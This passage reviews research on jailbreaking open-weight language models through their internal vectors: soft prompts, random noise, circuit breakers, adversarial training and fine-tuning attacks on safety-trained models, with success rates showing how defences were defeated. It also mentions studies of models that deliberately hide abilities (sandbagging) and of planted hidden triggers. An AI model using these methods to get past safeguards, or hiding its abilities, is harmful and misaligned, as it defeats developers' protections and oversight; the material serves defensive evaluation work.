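Text attacks often work on models other than the one used to find them. Zou and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on open-weight models and then used them successfully against commercial chatbots. Soft prompts don't seem to transfer between models in this way. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, beginning with a proof for a simplified case.

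Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. A second network stores the same information in different coordinates. Its internal vector is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its weights are $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and an attack that alters $x$, such as a typed suffix, works equally well on both. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the internal vector changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which are usually different.

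The toy model from the previous section shows how a soft prompt can fail when copied to another model. Its logit for "Sure" was $-4 + a - 2b$, and the soft prompt $(2,-2)$ raised the probability of "Sure" to 88%. Suppose a second model stores the same two coordinates in the opposite order, so that its logit is $-4 - 2a + b$. The token at $(-1,-2)$ in the first model is at $(-2,-1)$ in the second, and it gives "Sure" a probability of 27% in both. Copying the soft prompt $(2,-2)$ unchanged to the second model gives a logit of $-10$ and a probability of about 0.005%, which is lower than with no attack.

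If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, Gupta and colleagues can calculate how much of the best attack's effect carries over. The fraction is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 4,096 numbers per vector, this is 1.2%. The chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the calculation illustrates the obstacle but does not predict actual transfer rates.

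They then tested eight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, in three groups by vector length, because a model can't take a soft prompt made of vectors of another length. They optimised a universal soft prompt on one model with AdvBench requests, fed it to the others in the group, and had a judge model score the responses from 1 to 5 for being both helpful and harmful. They repeated every attack with five random starting points. The soft prompts overwhelmingly failed to make the other models' responses more harmful. However, the attacks were unstable, and some hardly worked on the model for which they had been optimised, so it is unsurprising that they failed on others. Gupta and colleagues say this instability limits their conclusions about language models. A parallel experiment with ten image classifiers, identical except for the random seed used in training, gives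 the explanation some independent support. Changes to the images carried over from one classifier to another, but changes to the internal vectors mostly did not.

Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 related models. Soft prompts optimised on one consistently worked on others, often as well as on the original target, even when the two models had been fine-tuned differently. They also fed the same texts to pairs of models and compared the internal vectors. The average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions) was above 0.9 for related models and below 0.05 for independently trained ones.

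A second similarity measure, which ignores rotations, was much less informative because it was above 0.99 for all the related pairs but also reached 0.99 for some unrelated pairs. This fits the proof, since a rotation is enough to stop the attack. Developers regularly fine-tune popular open-weight models and publish the results, so a soft prompt made for one release may well work on many models fine-tuned from it, though it poses little direct threat to unrelated models.

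### Small changes and random noise

Two 2026 papers describe attacks that change the vectors of the request itself instead of appending new ones. Their results suggest that refusal depends on the input staying very close to ordinary text.

Li and colleagues optimised small changes to the request's own vectors. Both judges found the final response harmful for 72% to 79% of AdvBench requests, depending on the model, and for 38% to 50% of HarmBench requests. The changed vectors stayed so close to the originals that rounding each one to the nearest real token gave back the original request. Most responses stayed on topic. The appended soft prompt had a success rate of only 18% on Llama 3.2, but that did not show that the model refuses firmly, since it gave harmful responses to 76% of the AdvBench requests under this attack.

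Retries may account for much of the final advantage of changing the request over appending a soft prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that changing the request is the better method. Li and colleagues gave their own attack up to four attempts at each request and the soft prompt only one. After the first attempt, their attack was behind the soft prompt on three of the four models, on both sets of requests, although these intermediate figures are available only for keyword scoring.

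Attacks failed on all four models for only 5% of AdvBench requests, compared with 36% of HarmBench requests. Li and colleagues suggest that HarmBench contains more requests that models consistently resist. Alternatively, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters may not know enough to answer some HarmBench requests, in which case those failures have little to do with safety training.

Dubey and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of each request, without any optimisation, and drew new noise for every try. With enough tries, all six of their models gave an unsafe response to each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another standard test set. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one unsafe response in 20 tries.

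| Model | Unaltered request | Soft prompt | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 95 | 93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 100 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 88 | 100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 70 | 100 |

The first three rows matter most, because the other models often complied without an attack. Llama 3.1 gave an unsafe response to only 8 of the unaltered requests in 20 tries, but with noise added, getting one took fewer than two tries on average. Qwen2.5 was the most resistant, with seven requests that had still not produced an unsafe response after 20 tries and one that took 160. The 100% figure for this model therefore depends on more tries than the other attacks were given. With 20 tries each, the soft prompt did slightly better than noise.

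Noise has an advantage partly because each try puts the model in a different state, whereas a finished soft prompt tends to produce the same kind of response every time. The scoring was also generous. Partial compliance counted as unsafe, as did a harmful phrase repeated in a loop, although Dubey and colleagues read every response that the judge model had marked unsafe. They tabulate eight requests for which only noise worked, seven of them for medical treatment plans or investment recommendations. They also mention two far more serious requests on which only noise succeeded.

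For some models, the noise was more than twice as large as the request's vectors, yet the models could still identify the request, which Dubey and colleagues find remarkable. The geometry behind the transfer result may be part of the reason. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector has only a tiny component along any particular direction, so even large noise may barely disturb the directions that carry the meaning. It is unclear why the noise should disturb refusal more than meaning.

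Noise is also better evidence than soft prompts, because it has no target and can't contain an answer. If a model refuses a request but answers it after someone adds noise, the content of the answer came from the model, whether or not it is accurate. So safety training had left these small models able to answer, and had made refusal the usual response only to inputs close to normal text.

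## Models trained to resist attacks on their internal vectors

Ordinary safety training had left the chat models in the previous section able to answer harmful requests. In 2024, researchers proposed two kinds of defence that work on a model's internal vectors. Circuit breakers change the vectors that the model forms while it writes harmful text. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the model's vectors during training so that it learns to refuse under attack. Both made many text attacks much less successful, but an attacker who can feed the model any vectors they choose still gets past them.

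### How circuit breakers work

Countless prompts can lead a model to write the same harmful text, and a developer can't train against all of them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that the model has to pass through certain internal states to write that text, whatever the prompt. A defence that changes those states would not need to anticipate any particular attack. (Andy Zou also led the paper that introduced GCG.)

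The training uses one set of harmful responses and another of ordinary conversations, with examples of refusals added to the second set for models that already refuse well. Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful examples because including them may trigger refusal in the model instead of producing the harmful vectors.

A frozen copy of the original model and a trainable copy then read the same text. Let $h(x)$ be the original's internal vector for a text $x$ at a chosen layer, and $h_{cb}(x)$ the trainable copy's vector at the same place. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless text $x_r$, the two losses are

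$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\, h_{cb}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\lVert h(x_r) - h_{cb}(x_r) \big\rVert_2 ,$$

and training minimises the weighted sum $c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r$. The first loss turns the vectors for harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, where the cosine is zero. The second keeps the vectors for harmless text where they were. The weight $c_s$ starts high and falls by half, while $c_r$ rises from zero until the two are equal.

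Suppose the original vector for a harmful sentence is $(3, 4)$. Before training, the copy has the same vector, so the cosine is 1. If training turns it to $(4, -3)$, the cosine and the loss are both zero. The later layers developed to work with $(3, 4)$ and can't process $(4, -3)$ well, so the model tends to break off into incoherent text. But $(4, -3)$ contains the same two numbers, in a different order and with one sign changed. A loss of zero therefore doesn't show that training has removed the information, although Zou and colleagues describe their method as removing the model's ability to produce harmful output.

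### The original evaluation

They applied the method to the chat models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and tested them on HarmBench requests with nine attacks and with no attack. The average success rate over these ten tests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3. On Llama 3, the success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% for GCG and from 84.9% to 3.3% for prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

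Scores on tests of general ability dropped by less than 1%. Refusals of harmless requests from a collection of real conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and nearly tripled for Llama 3, from 2.2% to 6.2%.

One of the nine attacks was a soft prompt attack. Its success rate fell from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3. It was still the most successful attack on the defended Llama 3. Zou and colleagues noted that it assumes an "unrealistically strong" attacker.

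### Three changes to the attack

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) were suspicious of these low rates. In other areas of machine learning, an attacker who can change continuous inputs without limit is expected to succeed every time. A rate of 10% could mean that the defence was exceptional or that the attack was not working properly. A month after the circuit breaker paper appeared, they repeated the test with three changes.

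Schwinn and Geisler's first change was to replace plain gradient descent, whose results depended heavily on the step size, with the signed steps described earlier. The second was to start the soft prompt from the vectors of an ordinary sentence instead of those for a row of x's. With the original starting point, the models often produced the affirmative opening and then wrote more x's. The judge counted this as a failed attack, which made the defence look stronger than it was. The new starting point fixed the problem. The third change was to judge 20 responses from different points in the optimisation.

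The table gives the success rates in per cent. The last row comes from the NeurIPS paper by Schwinn and colleagues.

| Soft prompt attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no circuit breakers | 92.1 | 80.4 |
| Original attack, circuit breakers | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New update rule and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 responses judged | 100 | 100 |
| Universal soft prompt, unseen requests | 97.5 | 96.25 |

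Roughly half of the increase came from repairing the attack and half from counting repeated attempts. The circuit breakers gave some protection against an attacker who gets only one response, since the defended models then withstood more than two fifths of the requests. The judge's errors add up over repeated attempts, but they probably don't explain the 100% success rate. When Schwinn and Geisler checked random responses by hand, they found one that the judge had wrongly accepted, but other responses to the same request were genuine successes. Among 20 rejected responses, they found three that the judge should have accepted.

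Schwinn and Geisler thank the team behind the defence for publishing its models and code and for helping with the re-test. Both teams agree that soft prompts are an unrealistic threat to closed models, but anyone can download the two defended models. The attack also succeeded 100% of the time on undefended models, so the weakness was not specific to circuit breakers.

For the NeurIPS paper, Schwinn and colleagues ran the attack on the defended models for 2,000 steps instead of the usual 200. The individual attacks again reached 100% success. With universal soft prompts, the defended models complied with 96% to 98% of unseen requests, so they could still write such responses. The rate for undefended Llama 2 was lower, at 91.6%, but that attack ran for only a tenth as many steps, so the comparison doesn't show that circuit breakers made models easier to attack.

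Circuit breakers do stop some other interventions on a model's internals. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested models that hide an ability unless the user supplies a password. Pushing an internal vector towards its value in the unlocked state recovered 99% of the hidden performance, but the same edit recovered nothing once circuit breakers were added. According to the paper, the rerouting happens each time the model runs, so later layers undo a fixed edit made in earlier ones. The paper also notes that this protection does not extend to soft prompts optimised for each input. This is probably because the gradient for a soft prompt also passes through the rerouting layers, which lets the attacker search for vectors that the rerouting doesn't catch.

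### Text attacks on the same models

Even if soft prompts defeat circuit breakers, the defence might protect a model from people who can only type. GCG had almost no success against the defended Llama 3, but it seems an especially poor test of a model trained to break off partway through a harmful answer, because GCG optimises only for an affirmative opening. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which GCG gave the opening a probability above 60% and the model still completed the answer harmlessly.

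Their attack has the model write whole responses during the optimisation and rewards the harmful ones. If $\tilde{x}$ is the altered prompt and $R(y)$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how harmful response $y$ is, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\big[R(y)\big].$$

The objective maximises the average harmfulness of the responses the model generates. Sampled text isn't differentiable, so the attack estimates the gradient from a few responses, raising the probability of those that score above average and lowering that of the rest. Combined with GCG, this objective raised the success rate on the defended Llama 3 from 2% to 23%, counting one response per request. On the undefended model, the rate rose from 35% to 73%.

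The same judge model supplied the reward and the final score, so the attack may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, although Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of responses. They also report a 50% success rate for attacks that started from harmful responses already obtained from the undefended Llama 3. This figure needs more caution because it covers only requests on which the ordinary attack had beaten the undefended model. The attacker also started with an answer, which works like an answer target, though a suffix of 20 real tokens can't hold much of that answer.

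In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported a stronger result in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack prompts, with feedback on how well each one worked. The prompts succeeded against circuit breakers on every HarmBench request they tried. These prompts were ordinary text, so the defence had failed against typed prompts as well. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that the attacks were not merely fooling the judge.

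They attribute the failure to training on a fixed set of known attacks, but this explanation doesn't fit circuit breakers very well. Zou's team trained that defence on harmful responses and deliberately avoided training on attacks.

Another re-test used structured output, a feature that forces a model's answer into a given format. According to *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025), circuit breakers gave the public Llama 3 model meaningful protection when an attacker exploited only this feature, but they were not enough when the attacker also disguised the request with an automatically written prompt. The paper suggests that the disguise keeps the model from forming the internal vectors that trigger the rerouting.

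*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to remove the information that distinguishes toxic from harmless text in a model's internal vectors. A small classifier predicts from each token's vector whether the token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation of the same prompt. Training improves the classifier while changing the language model to make the classifier fail. A second loss term keeps the language model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model. Unlike a cosine loss, this method penalises a model that has only changed the direction of its vectors, because the classifier can learn to recognise the new direction.

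The method left less toxicity than the alternatives on GPT-2, and Sepahvand and colleagues report that it better resisted further fine-tuning and a version of GCG adapted to unlearned models. They tested only models of up to 2 billion parameters and did not try soft prompts. The classifier is also applied only to the last layer before the output, so earlier layers may still contain information that it can no longer detect in the last one. Toxic language is as much a style as a body of knowledge, which may make it easier to erase.

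### Putting the attack inside the training

Adversarial training is older than chat models and comes from work on image classifiers. In the notation used for soft prompts, its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(e(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part simulates the attack. It searches for the change $\delta$ to the input vectors $e(x)$, within the size limit $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss on the wanted response $y$. The outer part is the defense, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that worst-case loss. In practice, each round runs a few attack steps and then updates the weights once, so the attack adapts as the model improves.

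In the earlier toy model, the logit for "Sure" was $-4 + a - 2b$. If an attacker may change $a$ and $b$ by at most 0.5 each, the best attack raises the logit to $-2.5$ and the probability of "Sure" from about 2% to about 8%. Suppose that adversarial training shrinks the two weights to a tenth of their size, so that the logit becomes $-4 + 0.1a - 0.2b$. The same attacker can now barely change the probability. But an attacker with no size limit can use $a = 20$ and $b = -20$, which gives 88%, the same as $(2, -2)$ gave before training. The training means the attack must be ten times as large, but only weights of exactly zero would prevent it, and a model with those weights would ignore its input.

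The main obstacle to adversarial training of language models was the amount of computation it required. R2D2, a method published with HarmBench, runs GCG during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to update a single adversarial example, because GCG tests many candidate prompts. The paper's method changes the prompt's vectors directly in ten steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, for a total of 20 passes. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs about 166 million passes, while the two versions of the paper's method need about 234,000 and 553,000, partly because they train on fewer examples.

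The inner attack also has a more specific goal than in the general formula. For a harmful request, it looks for the change $\delta$ that makes a particular harmful response $\hat{y}$ most likely. The weights then move to lower

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid e(x)+\delta) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid e(x)+\delta),$$

where $y$ is a refusal. Like gradient ascent in unlearning, the second term has no floor, and models that pushed it too far stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore weaken each term sharply once it passes a cut-off. The first version, CAT, adds ordinary training on harmless conversations. The second, CAPO, does without them and instead compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's, much as direct preference optimisation does.

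Latent adversarial training applies $\delta$ to the model's middle layers instead of its input. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) argues that a bad behaviour may be easier to trigger there than through any input developers think to try. The training is meant to prepare models for unforeseen failures, such as new kinds of jailbreak, and the paper says it is not a defence against attackers who can reach the internal vectors. On a combined measure of accuracy and robustness to new attacks, the method improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68% for image classifiers but only 1.1% for text classifiers. In some settings, both kinds of training made a language model respond more strongly to a hidden trigger that the experimenters had planted.

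### What the training gained and what it cost

The table shows the success rates of two text attacks, in per cent, before and after CAT. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The last two columns show the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
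|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 | 6.74 → 5.81 |

Training on small changes to vectors protected all three models against strings of odd tokens, even though the training had never used such strings. It protected two of them much less against fluent rewording, perhaps because a reworded request lies far from the original in the embedding space. CAPO did better on Phi-3-mini, where none of the three main attacks succeeded and the model still answered 90% of the harmless requests. The attack figures come from only 40 requests, so a single request changes a result by 2.5 percentage points.

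The attacks during training seem to have made the models more resistant to GCG. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-mini on the same kind of data without attacking them, GCG's success hardly changed.

Standard tests can fail to show that such training makes a model refuse harmless requests. Multiple-choice tests usually leave out the markers that identify text as a chat, and a model may answer well without them but refuse in a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 exam questions to the models as chat messages, their adversarially trained Zephyr, a relative of Mistral, refused 217 and the R2D2 model refused 308. The original Zephyr refused none. The R2D2 model also answered fewer than half of the 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied if the user began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data had mostly been blunt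 commands, so it had partly learned to refuse blunt commands, even harmless ones. Polite wording sometimes got it to answer harmful requests too.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained models against attacks on both the input vectors and four internal layers, again aimed at particular harmful responses. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% and prefilling's from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on an exam-style test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In this experiment, most of the gain in robustness came from extra refusal training, which without any attacks reduced GCG's success rate to 3.9% and prefilling's to 13.5%, with no loss on the exam.

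All six of their robustness tests used text, so they don't show how well the model resists a soft prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues did test their models with soft prompts, to check that the attack used in training was working. Their models resisted attacks within the size limit better than the originals did. Without a limit, the attack drove the loss to zero on every model, including those trained to resist it, and produced an affirmative opening for every harmful request. They did not report whether harmful content followed, so the result shows that the refusal failed but not how useful the answers were.

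The result agrees with the toy model. The size limit in these experiments was a small fraction of the length of a typical token's vector, but the vectors in an appended soft prompt can be any length. A soft prompt also adds new vectors, which the training never did.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The original tests had typically used a fixed list of known jailbreaks, or a standard attack with little computing power. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of them. They argue that evaluators should assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has ample computing power, and that a defence is not secure if it can be broken in a day on a group of rented processors.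 They also recommend including human attackers in evaluations. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants in a public competition together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

A defence can change which attack works best. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of choosing among nine attacks on Google's Gemma 3. The attacks with the highest risk before the defence intervened had an average risk score of 0.97, which dropped to 0.57 afterwards. The attacks with the highest risk after the defence intervened had started at 0.91 and dropped only to 0.87. An evaluator who tests the defence only with the strongest attack on the undefended model would therefore greatly overestimate the protection.

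In the circuit breaker paper, Zou and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads the model's internal vectors and stops the response when it detects harmful content. On Mistral, the better version let through 13.0% of soft prompt attacks, compared with 15.7% for rerouting. They point out that the attacker did not know about the monitor or optimise against it, so it still needs to be tested against an attacker who does. An attacker using an open-weight model could also choose not to run the monitor.

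Evaluators have no reliable automatic text attack that they can apply to any defence, and Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based text attacks unreliable. Soft prompts partly fill this gap for open-weight models, because they don't have to match real tokens. Schwinn and Geisler recommend them as a sanity check. If an attack with no size limit fails, the evaluator should first suspect a fault in the attack. Because such an attack is expected to succeed, a 100% success rate is of little use for comparing defences. The number of optimisation steps needed, or the success rate for a single response, would show how much work a defence adds for the attacker.

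If developers claim that a defence removes an ability, the evaluator also has to check whether the model's answers under attack are correct. None of the re-tests of circuit breakers reports how often the answers were correct.

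## Twenty-one open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering

In the 2024 comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, a universal soft prompt got Llama 2 to comply slightly more often than fine-tuning did. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in *TAMPERBENCH*, a much larger comparison of nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples did the most damage, while the soft prompt attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

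### The models and the attacks

Sixteen of the models are base and chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The other five are versions of the Llama 3 8B chat model that research teams had trained to resist attacks.

Eight of the nine attacks are forms of fine-tuning. Two use ordinary text from books, to test how much damage a well-meaning user might do. One of these changes all the weights, and the other uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Another two apply the same methods to harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and a fifth uses French translations of such examples. The remaining three are kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", in which every harmful training example contains a set phrase, such as a claim that the request is educational. The model learns to comply when a request contains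 the phrase.

The ninth attack is the soft prompt attack, with the improvements Schwinn and Geisler made when they re-tested circuit breakers. It changes no weights, but Hossain and colleagues count it as tampering because it manipulates the model's vectors directly.

For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The reported result is the most harmful one in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question.

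### How the benchmark measures harm

StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests with its own scoring method. A judge model decides whether a response refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$(1-r)\cdot\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for specificity and $c$ the rating for convincingness. A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. A response rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5, although a judge that only decides between success and failure might count it as a complete success.

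An earlier version of the paper, which used weaker attacks, reports the three parts of the score separately. After malicious tampering, the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model refused 15% of requests on average, and its answers averaged 4.58 for specificity and 4.64 for convincingness. The formula gives 0.77 for these averages, which matches the overall score in the paper. The score does not measure whether an answer is correct, so a confident, detailed wrong answer can score as high as accurate instructions.

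The limit on lost ability deals with part of this problem. In the earlier version, the search without a limit found a setting that made one defended model look as harmful as possible but reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 40% to 0%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers to the exam. It no longer refused, but it probably could not have helped anybody.

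MMLU-Pro serves as a proxy for general ability. When tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. MMLU-Pro is a less direct measure of whether a model can still help with a particular crime.

### What the attacks achieved

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 and ordinary harmful fine-tuning 0.81 to 0.82. The difference is small, and all the fine-tuning scores are probably a little too high, because the search picked the best of 40 results using the same score that the paper reports.

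Fine-tuning on harmless text also weakened refusals. In the earlier version, the average score after such training was 0.34 for the Qwen3 8B chat model and between 0.41 and 0.62 for the versions of Llama 3 8B.

A model can score high after an attack that removed little, if its score was already high. The Mistral chat model scored 0.65 before any tampering.

The table shows average scores over the malicious attacks, this time from a small model trained to imitate the StrongREJECT judge.

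| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The Llama chat models, which have had safety training, ended up more harmful than the base models, which have not. The separate ratings in the earlier version suggest that this is because the tampered chat models wrote more specific and convincing answers, while refusing about as often as the tampered base models. Their training had made them better at following instructions, and they kept this skill after the attack. With Qwen3, the chat models refused more often than the base models and gave weaker answers.

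Small models can look safer than they are for a similar reason. In the earlier version, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.69 and the largest 0.83, although they refused at nearly the same rate (15% and 12%). Most of the difference came from the small model's poorer answers.

### The five defended models

Two of the defended models use methods covered in the previous section, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. A third uses CRL, which extends circuit breakers by also pulling the internal vectors of different harmful requests close together, so the model can't distinguish them well enough to give a detailed answer. The fourth uses ReFAT, which trains the model to keep refusing while a simulated attacker removes the internal feature associated with refusal.

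The fifth, TAR, is the only one of the five designed mainly against fine-tuning. At each step of the defence, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data (for 64 steps in the original method), then changes the starting weights so that the attacked model would behave more safely. With $\theta$ for the starting weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, the central objective is

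$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the attacked model is safe. This has the same structure as adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes weights instead of input vectors.

All five models exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack, but their averages over the malicious attacks differ more. The small judge model's scores averaged 0.41 for TAR and 0.70 for CRL, compared with 0.76 for the undefended Llama 3. An attacker would therefore have to search harder for an attack that breaks TAR, but would eventually find one.

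CRL looked much better in the earlier version of the paper, where it was apparently the model called "Triplet", averaging 0.52 against 0.77 for the undefended model. In that version, ordinary harmful fine-tuning used only 64 examples, and 2% of the jailbreak-tuning data was harmful. The final version used 1,350 examples for every fine-tuning attack, all of them harmful in the malicious ones, and most of CRL's advantage disappeared. Stronger attacks can't fully explain the changes between versions, though, because TAR's average fell from 0.56 to 0.41.

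TAR's own paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), reports a more modest gain. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that succeeded before tampering, the average percentage after five fine-tuning attacks, and a conversation quality score out of 10.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Before tampering | After fine-tuning | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 14.7 | 72.5 | 8.1 |
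| Circuit breakers | 1.4 | 84.8 | 8.0 |
| TAR | 31.4 | 63.9 | 6.3 |

Circuit breakers gave the best protection before fine-tuning and the worst after it, so a model's resistance to prompts does not reliably predict its resistance to changed weights. TAR did best after fine-tuning, but attackers still succeeded with almost two thirds of the requests. Before any tampering, the TAR model complied with harmful requests more than twice as often as the ordinary model. According to the paper, preventing this was not a priority, and developers could try combining TAR with a defence like circuit breakers.

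TAR also makes the model less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 16% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored 44%. Some of the loss was due to formatting, because 22% of the TAR model's responses did not give an answer letter as instructed. When Hossain and colleagues had a judge model accept answers in words, the score rose to 24%, but the other defended models still scored far higher, at 40% or more.

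This makes TAR's low harm score harder to interpret. A model that answers exam questions badly will probably also write less specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. The ability limit doesn't correct for this, because it is set relative to each model's own score before the attack. For a model that starts at 16%, a loss of 10% is only nine of the 560 questions, so chance may also affect which attacks stay within the limit. However, lost ability doesn't fully explain the low harm score, because in the earlier version TAR also refused 32% of requests after malicious tampering, about twice the undefended model's 15%.

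A variant of TAR built for unlearning had an even larger side effect. It scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original Llama 3, according to the model table in LLM-GAT's *LLM GAT* collection on Hugging Face.

### Why the ranking changed

The two studies differed in which attack got more attempts. In the 2024 study, a soft prompt usually got 20 attempts per request, while fine-tuning got one short run on 100 conversations. In the 2026 study, fine-tuning got the best of 40 searches and more than ten times as much data. The soft prompt attack used one fixed configuration with 100 optimisation steps, whereas Schwinn and colleagues had used 2,000 against circuit breakers.

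Judging 20 responses instead of one nearly doubled the success rate of Schwinn and Geisler's attack on the circuit breaker version of Llama 3. The 2026 paper's description of the attack doesn't mention judging multiple responses, so its results are probably closer to single-response figures.

The 2024 study also seems to have underestimated fine-tuning. In a separate test on a Llama 3.1 chat model, Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful training examples from 64 to 3,000. The best scores rose to around 0.7 with a comparable level of ability. Adding more optimisation algorithms to the search made little difference.

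The scoring method may also have contributed, because StrongREJECT gives a vague but compliant response partial credit at most. In Li and colleagues' tests, soft prompts often stopped a model from refusing without getting it to provide what the attacker wanted. But neither comparison scored the same responses with both methods, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The ability limit can't explain why fine-tuning came out ahead. It only excludes some of the fine-tuning results, and removing it couldn't lower fine-tuning's scores.

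Schwinn and colleagues had found that their universal soft prompt took less compute than fine-tuning, but the 2026 study also reversed this result. Its soft prompt attack took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, which is why Hossain and colleagues did not search for better settings. The results probably differ because Hossain and colleagues optimised a new soft prompt for each request, whereas a fine-tuned model can answer any number of requests. The 2024 comparison also used a different model, Llama 2, which is not among the 21.

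The 2026 results therefore show that fine-tuning with carefully tuned settings does more damage than an untuned soft prompt. No one has tested whether a longer optimisation, better settings or a universal soft prompt would close the gap. A test would have to use the same model, requests, judge and computing budget for both attacks, and score the same number of responses from each.

### What developers test and report

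An attacker who fine-tunes a model can upload the altered version for anyone to use, a practical advantage that the scores don't measure. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

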